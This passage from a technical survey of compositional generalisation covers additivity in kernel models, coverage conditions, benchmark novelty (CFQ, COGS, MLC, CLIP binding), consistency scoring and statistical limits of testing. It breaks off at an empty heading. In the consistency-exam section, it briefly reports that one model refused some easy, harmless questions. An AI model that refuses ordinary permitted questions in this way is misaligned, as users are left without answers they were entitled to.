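Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, analysed kernel models, which have no built-in composition function. A kernel model predicts by comparing a new input with each training example and adding up the examples' weights in proportion to their similarity to the input. Very wide neural networks behave like kernel models under some conditions. Lippl and Stachenfeld assume that the similarity K of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share.

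With two parts, K can take three values: k₀ for no shared parts, k₁ for one and k₂ for two. We can write it as

K = k₀ + (k₁ − k₀)·[same shape] + (k₁ − k₀)·[same colour] + (k₂ − 2k₁ + k₀)·[same pair],

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if false. A novel composition never matches a training pair, so its last bracket is always zero. What remains is a constant, a number that depends on the shape and a number that depends on the colour. The model can fit any training answers, using the last term to memorise them, but on new pairs it can only add. Their general theorem covers any number of parts and says that the prediction is a sum of one value for each part or group of parts that occurred together in training.

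We can therefore know in advance that these models cannot do some tasks. They cannot complete the multiplication table, because an additive rule requires f(2, 2) + f(3, 3) = f(2, 3) + f(3, 2), but the left side should be 13 and the right side 12. They also cannot extend "same group" judgements to new pairs. Suppose A and B belong to one group, D and E to another, and a positive output means "same group". Additivity requires f(A, B) + f(D, E) = f(A, E) + f(D, B), but the left side should be positive and the right side negative.

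An additive task does not guarantee success either. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained models to add two hidden values between −4 and 4, using only pairs in which at least one value was 0. The models fitted the training pairs perfectly, but on new pairs their output was m times the right answer, where

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is the number of values whose full row and column appear in training, and S, which is at most one half, measures how strongly the model's internal representation encodes each single part rather than the pair as a whole. With p = 1 and S = 0.4, m is two thirds, so the model answers 4 when the right answer is 6. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. Training spreads the answer over all available features, including a term for the exact pair, and that term is absent for new pairs. With p = 4 and the same S, m rises to 0.89, and it approaches 1 as p grows.

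Ordinary deep networks showed the same pattern on pairs of images. Their answers on new pairs were too small by a roughly constant factor, and the factor moved closer to 1 when training covered more rows and columns. In another task, a context cue told the network which of two features to use. When the researchers held out a large group of feature combinations, the cue alone predicted the right answer for two thirds of the training data, and the networks scored below chance on the held-out group. The networks scored above chance when the researchers held out fewer combinations.

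The exact results apply only to kernel models, and networks that learn new internal features need not follow them. Lippl and Stachenfeld give no numerical bounds for deep networks and did not test large language models. Their work still shows that a model can receive perfectly separated parts as input and fit an additive task exactly, yet get nearly every new sum wrong.

### Covering every local interaction

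Addition and known composition functions both limit how parts may interact. Three recent papers drop that limit and instead make stronger assumptions about the training data. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a peacock eating rice. A model's training pictures may not include one, but they may include a chicken eating rice, and both birds have beaks. The paper describes a picture as the product of layers of hidden variables, from "peacock" down to details such as "beak touching rice". A model can handle a new combination if, for every hidden variable, some training combination covered the full range of that variable's direct inputs. Different variables can rely on different training combinations, so the model can use pictures of a chicken eating rice for the beak and pictures of a peacock on its own for the tail. The condition is easier to meet when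 each variable has few inputs.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* gives a similar condition for step-by-step reasoning. A "local witness" is a training example in which a particular choice, such as substituting an expression into an equation, occurs in the same immediate context as in the new problem. The paper proves that if every local choice in a new problem has a witness, the learned pieces fit together without contradiction. This result is weaker than a guarantee that a trained model will get the answer right.

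The same paper found that practice on joined steps helped a language model much more than practice on single steps. The model first learned from worked solutions to problems that chained three string operations, and scored 4.8% on new chains of four. The researchers then trained it further by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers. The score rose to 14.8% when the practice problems used single operations, and to 42.6% when they chained three. The paper also proves that if worked solutions show only some of the valid ways to solve each problem, no number of them can certify a step that occurs only in the other ways.

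*AnyGoal* applies the idea to predicting an environment's next state. Suppose each quantity in that state depends on only a few of the current quantities, through its own mechanism. The current quantities may then form a new combination even though each mechanism's inputs appeared in training. If the model has learned each mechanism correctly for those inputs, it can predict the next state.

An invented case shows how much data this can save. Suppose an input has ten properties with ten possible values each, and the output is nine numbers, each of which depends on two neighbouring properties. There are ten billion possible inputs, but 100 training examples can be enough. In each example, the properties alternate between two values (a, b, a, b and so on), and the 100 examples use every choice of a and b. Every neighbouring pair of properties then takes all 100 of its value combinations. However,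 the third property always equals the first in these examples, so we must already know which of the two the first output depends on.

These conditions would still require training to include all 100 cells of the table of shapes and colours. The table's single output depends on both shape and colour, so the "local" input is the whole pair.

| Condition | What training data must contain | What must also be true |
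|---|---|---|
| Known composition function | every state of every part, with enough variety to reveal its whole contribution | model and task combine parts in the same way |
| Object slots | every state of every object, in a convex set of scenes | each pixel depends on one object; the decoder is additive; the encoder inverts it on new scenes |
| Support containment | for each hidden variable, a combination that covers the full range of its direct inputs | the model has recovered the hidden variables and their links |
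| Local witnesses | every local choice in its immediate context | the model has recovered the separate steps |
| Sparse mechanisms | every joint input to each mechanism | the model has learned each mechanism correctly |

Trained models can fall short in the right-hand column. *AnyGoal* gave some predictors the true state of the environment, so they did not have to work it out from images. Planning worked at least as well as before on new tasks that only involved moving through free space. On tasks that involved contact, such as pushing a block, success fell and prediction errors often grew by a factor of ten to a thousand, even though every individual quantity stayed within its training range. During contact, the effect of an action depends on the exact arrangement of the objects, so each mechanism has many joint inputs and the training data are less likely to cover them.

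### Coverage that a computer can calculate

Most of these conditions refer to hidden variables, but *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines one that a program can check from the training set alone, at least for fixed-length inputs of discrete tokens. Two fragments of input are equivalent if swapping one for the other left the output unchanged in at least k training contexts and changed it in none. An input lies within k-coverage, which is unrelated to Chen and colleagues' coverage profile, if a chain of such swaps leads from it to a training example. A learner that relies only on these swaps has no basis for an answer outside k-coverage.

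In the table of shapes and colours, coverage does not extend beyond the training set. Shapes 3 and 4 share one context, colour 1, and have different answers there. The same is true of every pair of shapes and every pair of colours, so none can be swapped for another. Because coverage uses no arithmetic, it determines none of the 81 cells outside the training set, all of which follow from the additive assumption.

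Chang and colleagues tested the idea on tasks where swapping was the main way to get the right answer. Each input had three tokens, and the output was f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), with both functions chosen at random. With 50 possible tokens, a transformer's accuracy outside coverage stayed near the chance level of 1 in 50, however long it trained. Within coverage, accuracy rose with k. A single shared context was not enough in practice. This makes sense because two fragments with different intermediate values agree in one context about 1 time in 50 by chance.

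They also proved that, with n possible tokens, the number of examples such a learner needs grows roughly as n to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k. The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the formula's 2.25 for k = 2. At that rate, doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as much data. The exponent stayed the same as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Training the models to output the intermediate value first reduced the data needed for longer chains.

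Tasks in which x₂ affects the output both through f₁ and directly remained difficult despite all of this. In these tasks, two fragments with the same intermediate value are interchangeable only if they also share x₂. Even with about 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations in training, the models did not reach full accuracy in the normal training time. After very long training, one model reached 96% accuracy, but it still represented the same intermediate value differently for each x₂.

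A model may still succeed on an input outside coverage, because coverage marks the limit of only one way of generalising. Chang and colleagues name two others: using general properties of a function (such as giving the same result whichever order its inputs come in) and reusing one operation in several places. They deliberately excluded both from their random functions, but both are common in ordinary language and arithmetic.

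### Scale and diversity

If the training data have the right structure, ordinary networks often learn the right rule without help. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, trained standard networks on large families of artificial tasks, where each task combined a few modules from a fixed set. In some runs they held out at least 99% of the tasks. Performance on held-out tasks improved with more tasks and larger networks, and the number of training tasks required grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules combined three at a time, R² on new combinations was between 0.95 and 1.00 for all six ways of describing the task to the network.

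They also proved that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every task would take exponentially many. The compact solution therefore becomes simpler relative to memorisation as the family grows, which may explain why training finds it, although the proof doesn't guarantee that it will.

Scale did not prevent performance from dropping when some modules never appeared in the training tasks, or when the modules split into groups that never mixed. In the second case, Redhardt and colleagues prove that different task families produce identical training data, as with the two blocks of 25 cells. Performance also suffered when a few modules were very rare in training, but not when a few were very common.

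Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount and the diversity of image data separately, and found that diversity drives generalisation. This is compatible with Redhardt and colleagues' result, because they scaled up the number of different tasks, which is a form of diversity. Pruthi and colleagues compared how often each function appears in each position, and next to every other function, in training and in testing. The more these frequencies differed between training and testing, the worse their transformers did, including those that wrote out intermediate results.

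Uselis and colleagues also found that covering more combinations pushes a network towards representing each input as a sum of one vector per concept. They prove that a few combinations are enough for perfect generalisation when a network has such a representation. Two widely used image models, DINO and CLIP, did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, which suggests that they only partly have this structure. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) argues in the other direction, that generalisation requires such a structure. Its standard for generalisation is that a simple classifier must succeed on all combinations, whichever permitted subset it was trained on. A model could fail to meet this strict standard and still do well from the training set it had.

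### Checking the assumptions

Some of these assumptions are easy to check from the model's design rather than its behaviour. For example, if a network's last step adds one number per part, anyone can confirm this by reading the code, and it holds for every input.

Behaviour alone is a poor way to confirm additivity. A model is additive on the whole table exactly when f(s, c) = f(s, 1) + f(1, c) − f(1, 1) for all 81 untrained pairs, so one failed equation is enough to refute the assumption. Each equation contains exactly one untrained cell, a different one each time. To confirm the assumption from outputs, a tester would therefore have to run the model on all 81 pairs, and would then no longer need the assumption.

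Richer training data allow a partial check. If training included the first two rows and the first two columns, it would cover 36 cells, 17 more than are needed to determine an additive rule. Multiplication would fail the check, since shape 2 with colour 2 gives 4 and an additive rule requires 3. We could put more trust in a rule that matched all 17 extra cells. But the rule "add the two numbers and subtract 1 if either is at most 2, and otherwise answer 0" also matches them and is wrong on the remaining 64 cells. Ruling it out requires another assumption about how the model learned, such as a preference for simple rules.

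Training data are easier to inspect when they are synthetic. *AnyGoal* used simulators that record every physical quantity, so it could compare the new tasks with the training data one quantity at a time. It required every value to fall within the training range, and at least 95% of samples to pass two further tests of whether they were typical. Chang and colleagues could calculate coverage because they knew every token and every example.

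None of this carries over easily to a model trained on web text. Pruthi and colleagues note that outsiders know little about what is in language models' training sets. A developer with full access would still need a list of the parts, a way to recognise them in running text, and knowledge of which parts interact. Redhardt and colleagues used artificial tasks for this reason, and say that finding suitable training distributions for real data remains an open question. The conditions in *Learning by Analogy* are even harder to verify because they include claims about hidden variables, such as the claim that a smooth, reversible function connects them to the image.

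The theorem about known composition functions also requires an exact match on the training distribution, which a finite test can't establish. Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues leave the case of small errors open, although their networks generalised well with an in-distribution R² of 0.957. They consider the composition function approximately known for objects in a scene or instruments in a piece of music, but write that for language it is unknown in advance and a model has to learn it.

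## Are the combinations in a benchmark really new?

The assumptions that would make in-distribution evidence sufficient are hard to check in large models, so researchers often test held-out combinations directly, as in SCAN and COGS. A high score on such a test is better evidence than a high score on in-distribution held-out data, but how much better depends on how new the combinations were to the model. A low score can also mislead, because the training data may not have determined the right answers.

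### Compound divergence

Keysers and colleagues devised a numerical measure of how good a split is. They built CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each with a matching database query. A program generated every question from 443 rules, so the researchers knew which rules went into each question and how they fitted together. The rules are the atoms, and the structures that several rules form are the compounds.

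Suppose a compound makes up a share p of all compounds in the training set and a share q in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

1 − Σ p^α · q^(1−α),

where the sum runs over all compounds. It is 0 if every share is the same in both sets and 1 if the sets have no compound in common. For compounds, Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.1, so that it matters much more whether a compound occurs in training than how often. A compound that makes up half of the test set and only 1% of the training set contributes 0.34 to the sum, about two thirds of what it would contribute if it were equally common in both. With α = 0.5, the value they used for atoms, it would contribute only 0.07.

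Their algorithm starts with empty training and test sets. It adds one question at a time, choosing the one that keeps compound and atom divergence closest to their targets, and sometimes removes a question to avoid getting stuck. The hardest splits have a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02, while a random split has zero for both. Three types of network scored between 97% and 99% on a random split of CFQ and between 15% and 19% on the hardest splits. Across splits, compound divergence explained more than 80% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained at most 22%. These networks date from 2019 or earlier and learned only from CFQ, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

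A divergence of 0.7 still leaves some compounds on both sides of the split. Developers can also weaken a test by adjusting a model's settings until it does well on one kind of hard split. Keysers and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the settings on a random split. Otherwise, the score shows only that a developer can make this type of network generalise in one known way.

### Practice on many small grammars

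Six years after their SCAN experiments, Lake and Baroni reported in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023) that a network could be systematic after all. Their method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), trains a network on a stream of small puzzles, each with its own hidden grammar. In one puzzle "dax" might mean red and "lug" "repeat the last colour", and in the next both words mean something else. The network reads 14 solved examples and then answers new queries without any change to its weights. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had answered Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

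Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, re-examined that conclusion. They treat benchmark accuracy as the weakest kind of evidence, and behavioural tests that change the structure of the puzzles in controlled ways as stronger. The strongest, in their view, would be an explicit grammar, recovered from the network's internals, that accounts for its answers. They used the first two kinds, which can expose a failure to apply rules but cannot prove that a network has them.

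After retraining, the 2023 transformer answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly. The queries came from 200 validation puzzles, each with three function rules, which say how to repeat or rearrange colours. In 178 of the puzzles, the three rules had forms that had already occurred together in training. Another 21 had a new combination of familiar forms, and one had a form that was absent from training. The transformer therefore mostly had to attach new words to familiar structures. Easy queries also made up most of the average. On queries whose outermost rule joined two strings of any length, the transformer scored 74.0%, and an LSTM with the same training scored 48.9%.

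Willkomm and colleagues then varied the length of the queries. The transformer's accuracy fell from 98.4% on inputs of two words to 64.5% on inputs of eight, although training had included inputs of up to eight words. Small errors adding up would not explain a fall this large. If each word carried the same independent risk of error, 98.4% on two words would imply about 94% on eight. The decline remained when the researchers kept the grammar and the 14 examples fixed. On inputs of nine words, one more than the longest training input, accuracy was 16.3%.

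The most revealing test used two rules that the transformer had seen in the examples. One rule, f, swaps whatever stands on either side of it, and the other, g, leaves the order unchanged. If the letters a to d stand for colours, "a f b" gives b a and "a g b" gives a b. In a grammar that applies g first, the query "a f b g c f d" joins b and c, and the two swaps then give d b c a. The transformer got every query of this form wrong, and about 80% of its answers were the ones that three f's would have given, here d c b a. When the researchers asked for the inner expression and the outer step as separate queries, it got both right in 98.8% of cases. It also answered every query with three f's correctly, so length was not the problem.

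The transformer scored 95.2% on the benchmark, but with the roles of f and g reversed, it answered only 2.6% of the full queries correctly, even though it answered both parts correctly in every case. Each part, rule and length was within the range of training, and f and g appeared together in both orders in the examples.

The transformer handled other new combinations well. Willkomm and colleagues found 19 pairings of a familiar left side of a rule with a familiar right side that had never occurred together in training. The transformer scored 95% on them and 96% on comparable familiar pairings. This looks like a pass by the definition of a novel composition, but only the hidden grammar was new. Because of the limit on output length, examples of these rules looked just like examples of other rules in the training data. When the researchers changed a single property of a rule's form, such as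 placing the function word first, accuracy on new queries fell to between 13% and 45%.

Lake and Baroni had said they expected MLC to work only on puzzles like those in training. That caveat covers the collapse beyond eight words and the failure on new rule forms, but not the failure on chains of two familiar rules. Lake and Baroni's comparison with people also still stands, because nobody has given people the chain test. Willkomm and colleagues trained each of their models only once, but the three models Lake and Baroni had released showed similar limits. All of these networks are small, and nobody has tested whether training on a wider range of puzzles would remove the failure or only move it to longer chains.

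### Different chains that compute the same function

A model can handle some combinations that were absent from training without doing anything new. Pruthi and colleagues call two chains of operations composition equivalent if they compute the same function. The simplest case uses an identity operation, which returns its input unchanged. "Shift, sort, identity" and "identity, shift, sort" are different chains, but both move each letter one place along the alphabet and then sort the result. If the first chain is in training and the second is in the test, a model can pass by reusing a function it has learned as a whole.

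Two chains can also give the same output for only some inputs. For example, one operation might keep only the vowels and another might return the most frequent letter. For "banana", both orders give "a", because the most frequent letter is a vowel. For "pepper", keeping the vowels first gives "e", but taking the most frequent letter first gives "p", which the vowel operation then removes, leaving nothing.

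Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers on chains of six such operations, using only the final outputs and no intermediate steps. They controlled how many test chains had an equivalent in the training set. Accuracy on the test chains rose from about 0% when none had an equivalent to about 80% when all did. A separate check of these two extremes gave 4% and 70%. None of the test chains had occurred in training, so an ordinary check for overlap would have passed every split.

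The result depends on catching weak equivalences too. The researchers treated two chains as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of random inputs. When they raised this threshold to 95%, accuracy was 84% on the split that was meant to share no equivalents, because many partly equivalent chains now counted as different. Screening a benchmark thoroughly is also hard. Six operations in chains of six give 46,656 chains, or about a billion pairs to compare, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function.

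Pruthi and colleagues used random lookup tables, which replace each letter with another, to remove equivalences. Almost any two chains of these tables compute different functions. Models trained only on final outputs learned the training chains but scored exactly 0% on new chains of every length from two to six. Adding an identity operation brought their scores close to 100%. Models trained to write out each intermediate result did nearly perfectly with or without the identity operation. Transformers can therefore compute new functions from familiar operations, but in these experiments they needed to learn the steps.

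The researchers also tested Meta's open language model Llama3-8B on predicting the output of short computer programs. Further training on programs helped much more when the training set included other implementations of the functions in the test. The pattern held when they replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not simply matching names to answers. But real programs differ in many ways at once, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

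They conclude that a test chain should count as unseen only if it computes a function that no training chain computes. This is the right standard for a claim that a model can work out new functions, but it may be too strict for other purposes. A model that ignores the identity operation wherever it occurs has learned a real property of that operation. A user who only needs correct answers on equivalent chains also has no reason to care how the model produces them. Using a score on equivalent chains to predict performance on chains that compute something new is risky.

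### When the test is unfair

Low scores on new combinations can also be misleading. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, compare two tasks from COGS, in which networks turn sentences into logical formulas. In the first, some names, such as "Paula", occur in training only as single words with their formulas, while other names occur as subjects and objects of sentences. A small transformer scored 98% when tested on sentences with "Paula" as a subject or object.

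In the second task, phrases such as "beside the table" occur only inside objects in training, as in "Emma ate the cake beside the table", but inside subjects in the test, as in "The cake beside the table burned". The same type of network scored 0%.

Jabbar and colleagues argue that the second task is unfair because the training data do not show that such phrases can occur in subjects. Languages do have restrictions like this. In English, we can say "the cat is asleep" but not "the asleep cat", although "sleepy" works in both positions. A learner that has seen a phrase only inside objects may reasonably infer that it can occur only there. In the first task, by contrast, the formula for "Paula" looks like the formulas of other names, and those names show where "Paula" can go.

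They tested this explanation by adding and removing evidence, using a revised version of COGS.

| Change | Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give "Paula" a formula like a verb's | "Paula" as subject | 92% | 3% |
| Remove all names from subjects in training | names as subjects | 92% | 22% |
| Add subjects that contain phrases with "beside" | phrases inside subjects | 4% | 87% |
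| Start from T5, a model already trained on ordinary text | phrases inside subjects | 0% | 76% |

The third row is the best evidence for their view. Phrases with "in" and "on" still occurred only inside objects, but a few examples with "beside" were enough for the network to learn that subjects can contain such phrases. The network was therefore able to learn the rule, but the earlier training data had not favoured it over the alternatives.

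One objection is that people might generalise from the same evidence. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and Smolensky, adults learned an invented language in which adjectives described only grammatical objects. When asked about new scenes, they used adjectives with subjects more often than chance. Jabbar and colleagues reply that adults already know at least one language and are used to learning from a few examples, so their starting point differs from that of an untrained network. They also say it is too early to conclude whether models generalise as people do on such tasks.

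The table of ten shapes and ten colours is unfair in the same sense. A model that adds has made no mistake in learning, even if the designer wanted it to multiply. The unfairness affects what we can infer from a failure about the model's ability to learn, but it does not make the model safe to use.

This objection does not apply to the two-rule chains. For each of their 3,000 sets of examples, Willkomm and colleagues listed every permitted grammar that fitted and checked that they all gave the same answers to the test queries. The examples were therefore enough to determine the answers, but the transformer still got them wrong.

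### Models whose training data are unknown

Jabbar and colleagues recommend using models already trained on ordinary text. That training fills gaps that make a task unfair, but it also makes novelty harder to establish. T5's training data almost certainly included English sentences with phrases inside their subjects, so that structure was not new to it. The researchers argue that the test was still fair and still new in the respect that mattered, because T5 came out before COGS and its training data is unlikely to have included the COGS formulas.

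With later models, a tester can seldom rely on dates in this way. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, use the term combination leakage for cases in which a model's original training included the test combinations. Removing a combination from the tester's training set guarantees that a network has never seen it only if the network learns from nothing else. A language model has already been trained on much of the web, so it may have seen a combination that the tester leaves out of a prompt or a later training set. Pruthi and colleagues, for example, had to assume that Llama3-8B had no earlier training on predicting program outputs, and supported the assumption by showing its scores before the further training.

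Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by showing a language model every example of a task and asking it to write a program that reproduces them. In their task, each of four letters controls four cells of a 4 × 4 grid, and each letter has two possible values, which gives 16 examples. A program that stores the effect of each letter separately needs a table of size 40, while one that lists all the examples needs one of size 320. The researchers convert the size to a score from 100 (separate effects) to 0 (a list), and count each wrong output against the program.

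OpenAI's o3-mini, one of the models tested, dates from early 2025. It scored 95.7 when each letter controlled one row of the grid, but 0.7 when each letter controlled four randomly placed cells. Its programs for the random grids still reproduced nearly all the examples, but they did so by listing them. The score therefore distinguishes a program that lists examples from one that applies a rule, even when both give correct outputs. However, a program that a model writes on request may not describe how the model finds answers when it isn't writing a program.

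### Familiar pairings in tests of CLIP

Familiar combinations can make a large difference in tests of image models. CLIP, an OpenAI model, judges how well a caption fits a picture. Many benchmarks test whether it can bind attributes to objects, for example by telling "a red cube and a blue ball" from "a blue cube and a red ball". Both captions contain the same words, so the model cannot choose the right one just by recognising the parts.

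Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest* (2026), tested nine versions of CLIP on artificial data for which they knew every pairing used in training. Accuracy was highest when all the pairings in a test were familiar, lower when some were new, and lowest when all were new.

They then looked at ARO VG-A, a widely used real benchmark in which the model has to choose between a correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. To estimate which pairings were familiar, they searched COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. The correct captions contained pairings from COCO 79.8% of the time, and the swapped captions 41.8% of the time. At these rates, a model could score 69% without looking at the picture if it picked the caption with a COCO pairing whenever only one caption had one, and guessed otherwise. Pure guessing would score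 50%.

Only 1.2% of the examples were free of pairings from COCO, so the benchmark as a whole tests very little of how models handle new pairings. Peng and colleagues also scored the models on only the examples where neither the correct nor the swapped caption had this advantage, and the ranking of the models changed. Two other benchmarks showed broadly the same drop from familiar to new pairings, with more noise.

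COCO serves here as a proxy for the data that developers used to improve CLIP's handling of combinations. That choice is reasonable because *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026) reports that the best of these improved models were all trained further on COCO. They averaged 56% to 58% across a range of benchmarks, compared with 52% for the original CLIP. Several of those benchmarks take their pictures from COCO or a related collection, although their tasks were constructed independently. A pairing missing from COCO may still have appeared in the much larger set of captioned pictures on which CLIP was first trained.

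Where the original training data are public, a tester can search them. *CREPE* (2023) built separate tests of familiar and new combinations for three public training sets. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* selected pictures of objects that never occurred together in the training data. How often each object occurred on its own predicted CLIP's performance on these pictures, which suggests that CLIP had learned the objects separately and could recombine them.

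This doesn't contradict the results on binding, because a model can recognise that a picture contains a cat and a bicycle without keeping track of which one is black. The full paper considers only combinations of objects, and says that binding attributes in scenes with several objects may be harder to predict. It also counts a picture of three objects as new if the three never appeared together, even if each pair did.

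This type of model can learn to bind concepts, meaning to recognise which ones belong to the same object, in new combinations. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) confirms that CLIP's binding does not carry over to new combinations, but the researchers also trained similar models from scratch on artificial scenes with up to two objects. As training covered a larger share of the possible objects, accuracy on the remaining ones rose sharply and came close to 100%. Recognising single concepts required much less coverage than binding them. Because the researchers had generated all the training data themselves, they could establish that the test objects were new.

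### Consistency as a stricter standard

A tester who can't ensure that the combinations are new can still require more than one correct answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 families of four questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions in a family need the same reasoning but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. The researchers ran each question six times on each of 18 recent models.

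Their strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four questions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. If a model got question j right in c_j of its six runs, the score for the family is

Π C(c_j, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs out of n, and the product runs over the four questions. For example, a model that makes one mistake in its 24 runs has an ordinary accuracy of 95.8%. Its family score is C(5, 4) / C(6, 4) = 5/15, or only 33%, because most choices of four runs include the mistake.

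The five best models got between 96% and 98% of answers right on a single try, but their family scores averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family score, 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind it on a single try and 29.4 points behind on the family score. Opus 5.5 fell short partly because it refused to answer some questions, and refusals count as failures.

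The average of 85.8% is low for such easy questions, but it is much higher than independent errors would produce. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would give 16 correct answers in a row only 61% of the time. The errors cluster on particular questions. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. There were 78 wrong answers in 108 runs of that variant, and 11 across the other three variants combined. A benchmark with only one of those three would have made the models look almost perfect.

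Among the 12 best models, most question families with any failures had them on just one question. Failing one question was only weakly related to failing the others in its family. Passing three questions in a family is therefore limited evidence that a model will pass the fourth, even though all four need the same reasoning.

*Humanity's First Exam* does not measure compositional generalisation. Nobody checked whether the combinations in its questions were absent from the models' training data, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. In another 8%, the model answered the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had been changed. That looks like a bias towards familiar combinations, but the model may also just have failed to read the question carefully.

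The failure rates do not carry over to everyday questions either. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on weak spots. Most of the 18 models came out after the questions were finished, which reduces this effect but does not remove it. A perfect family score would cover only four versions of a question, and guaranteeing success on untested versions would take far more tests.

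Repeating a question is no substitute for varying it. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try, and 97.5% when the researchers required four correct answers in a row to the same question. Nearly all of its mistakes were therefore on questions it got wrong almost every time, and a tester could repeat the other questions any number of times without finding those mistakes.

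## How many tests a guarantee would need

The number of tests a guarantee needs depends mainly on whether it covers average performance or every input. A guarantee about the average needs relatively few. If a model fails on at least 1% of combinations, its chance of passing 300 tests drawn independently at random is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If it passes all 300, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

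Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the general formula. If a model fails at rate r, the number of tests that will catch a failure with probability 1 − η is

ln(1/η) / r.

With η = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3, so ruling out a failure rate of 1% takes 300 tests, and ruling out a rate of one in a million takes 3 million. The formula doesn't include the total number of combinations or the model's design, so the same 300 tests are enough for a thousand combinations or for ten billion. But 1% of ten billion is 100 million, and the model could still be wrong on almost that many. If the model failed on only one of the ten billion combinations, a tester who never repeated an input would need 9.5 billion tests to have a 95% chance of finding it.

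The conclusion also holds only for the distribution that the tests came from. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with little snow, then used by a driver who meets snow on nearly every trip. Suppose the car always fails in snow, and 0.5% of trips in the test distribution have snow. There is a 22% chance that 300 tests drawn from it include no snow. Even a correct conclusion that the car fails on fewer than 1% of test trips would not help this driver. Srivastava also proves a limit on how accurately such tests can estimate the driver's own failure rate. If one test trip in a thousand has snow and the tester draws 100 trips, the worst-case expected error is at least ¼ × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 23 percentage points. A tester who knows about the snow can test in it, but for most models nobody has a complete list of such conditions.

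### Many environments at once

Wu and colleagues developed a general framework for such questions. They define a task as a distribution over test items and a rule for judging the model's outputs. A capability is any quantity that depends only on the judged outputs across a chosen family of tasks. In arithmetic, for example, each addition problem can be a separate task. The average error rate over all problems is then one capability, and the highest error rate on any problem is another.

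The tester in this framework knows the whole family, can try any input, and can choose each test based on earlier answers. The tester succeeds if, for every model in a given class, the estimate of the capability is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − η.

Estimating a separate error rate for each of m environments, such as hospitals or languages, is a problem between the average and the worst case. If the environments have no inputs in common, the number of tests has to grow in proportion to m/ε². To prove this, Wu and colleagues consider a model whose error rate in each environment is randomly set slightly above or slightly below one half. Results from one environment then carry no information about the others, and it takes roughly 1/ε² tests to determine whether each error rate is above or below one half.

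Environments that share inputs can share tests. The tester draws inputs z from one common distribution q and, to estimate the error rate in environment p, multiplies each result by p(z)/q(z). An input thus counts for more if it is more common in p than in q. The weighted results have the right average, but large weights make them noisy. The χ² divergence measures how uneven the weights are:

χ²(p ‖ q) = Σ q(z) · (p(z)/q(z) − 1)².

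It is zero if p and q are the same. Some choices of q suit one environment and leave another with very uneven weights. The χ² radius V is the divergence of the worst-served environment when the tester has chosen q as well as possible:

V = min over q of [ max over p of χ²(p ‖ q) ].

Wu and colleagues prove that roughly (1 + V) · log(m/η) / ε² tests are enough for all m environments together. Their method splits the weighted results into blocks and takes the median of the block averages, so a few very large weights cannot distort the estimate.

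This helps with some claims about combinations. Suppose there are ten properties with ten values each, and every pair of values from two different properties defines an environment, such as all inputs that are red and round. This gives 4,500 environments, each containing 1% of all combinations. If q is uniform over all combinations, the weights are 100 inside an environment and 0 outside it, so 1 + V is at most 100 instead of 4,500. The bound is lower because every combination belongs to 45 environments at once.

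If a model passes all of 114,000 random tests, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1% in each of the 4,500 environments. Testing each environment separately would take about 5.1 million tests. However, each of these failure rates is an average over the other eight properties. Fixing a third property makes 1 + V ten times as large, as does fixing each further property. Once all ten are fixed, each environment is a single combination, so no two environments overlap and sharing tests saves nothing.

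Wu and colleagues prove that any method needs a number of tests that includes a term proportional to log m, even when V is at most 1. They also prove that the number must grow with V, provided that no environment gives very large weights to inputs that are rare under q. Infinitely many environments can still be covered with a manageable number of tests if they resemble one another. For example, suppose the inputs are strings of k binary digits, each digit is 1 with probability θ, and every θ between 0 and 1 counts as an environment. The number of tests needed to cover all these environments grows only slightly faster than the square root of k.

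### Hiding a block of failures

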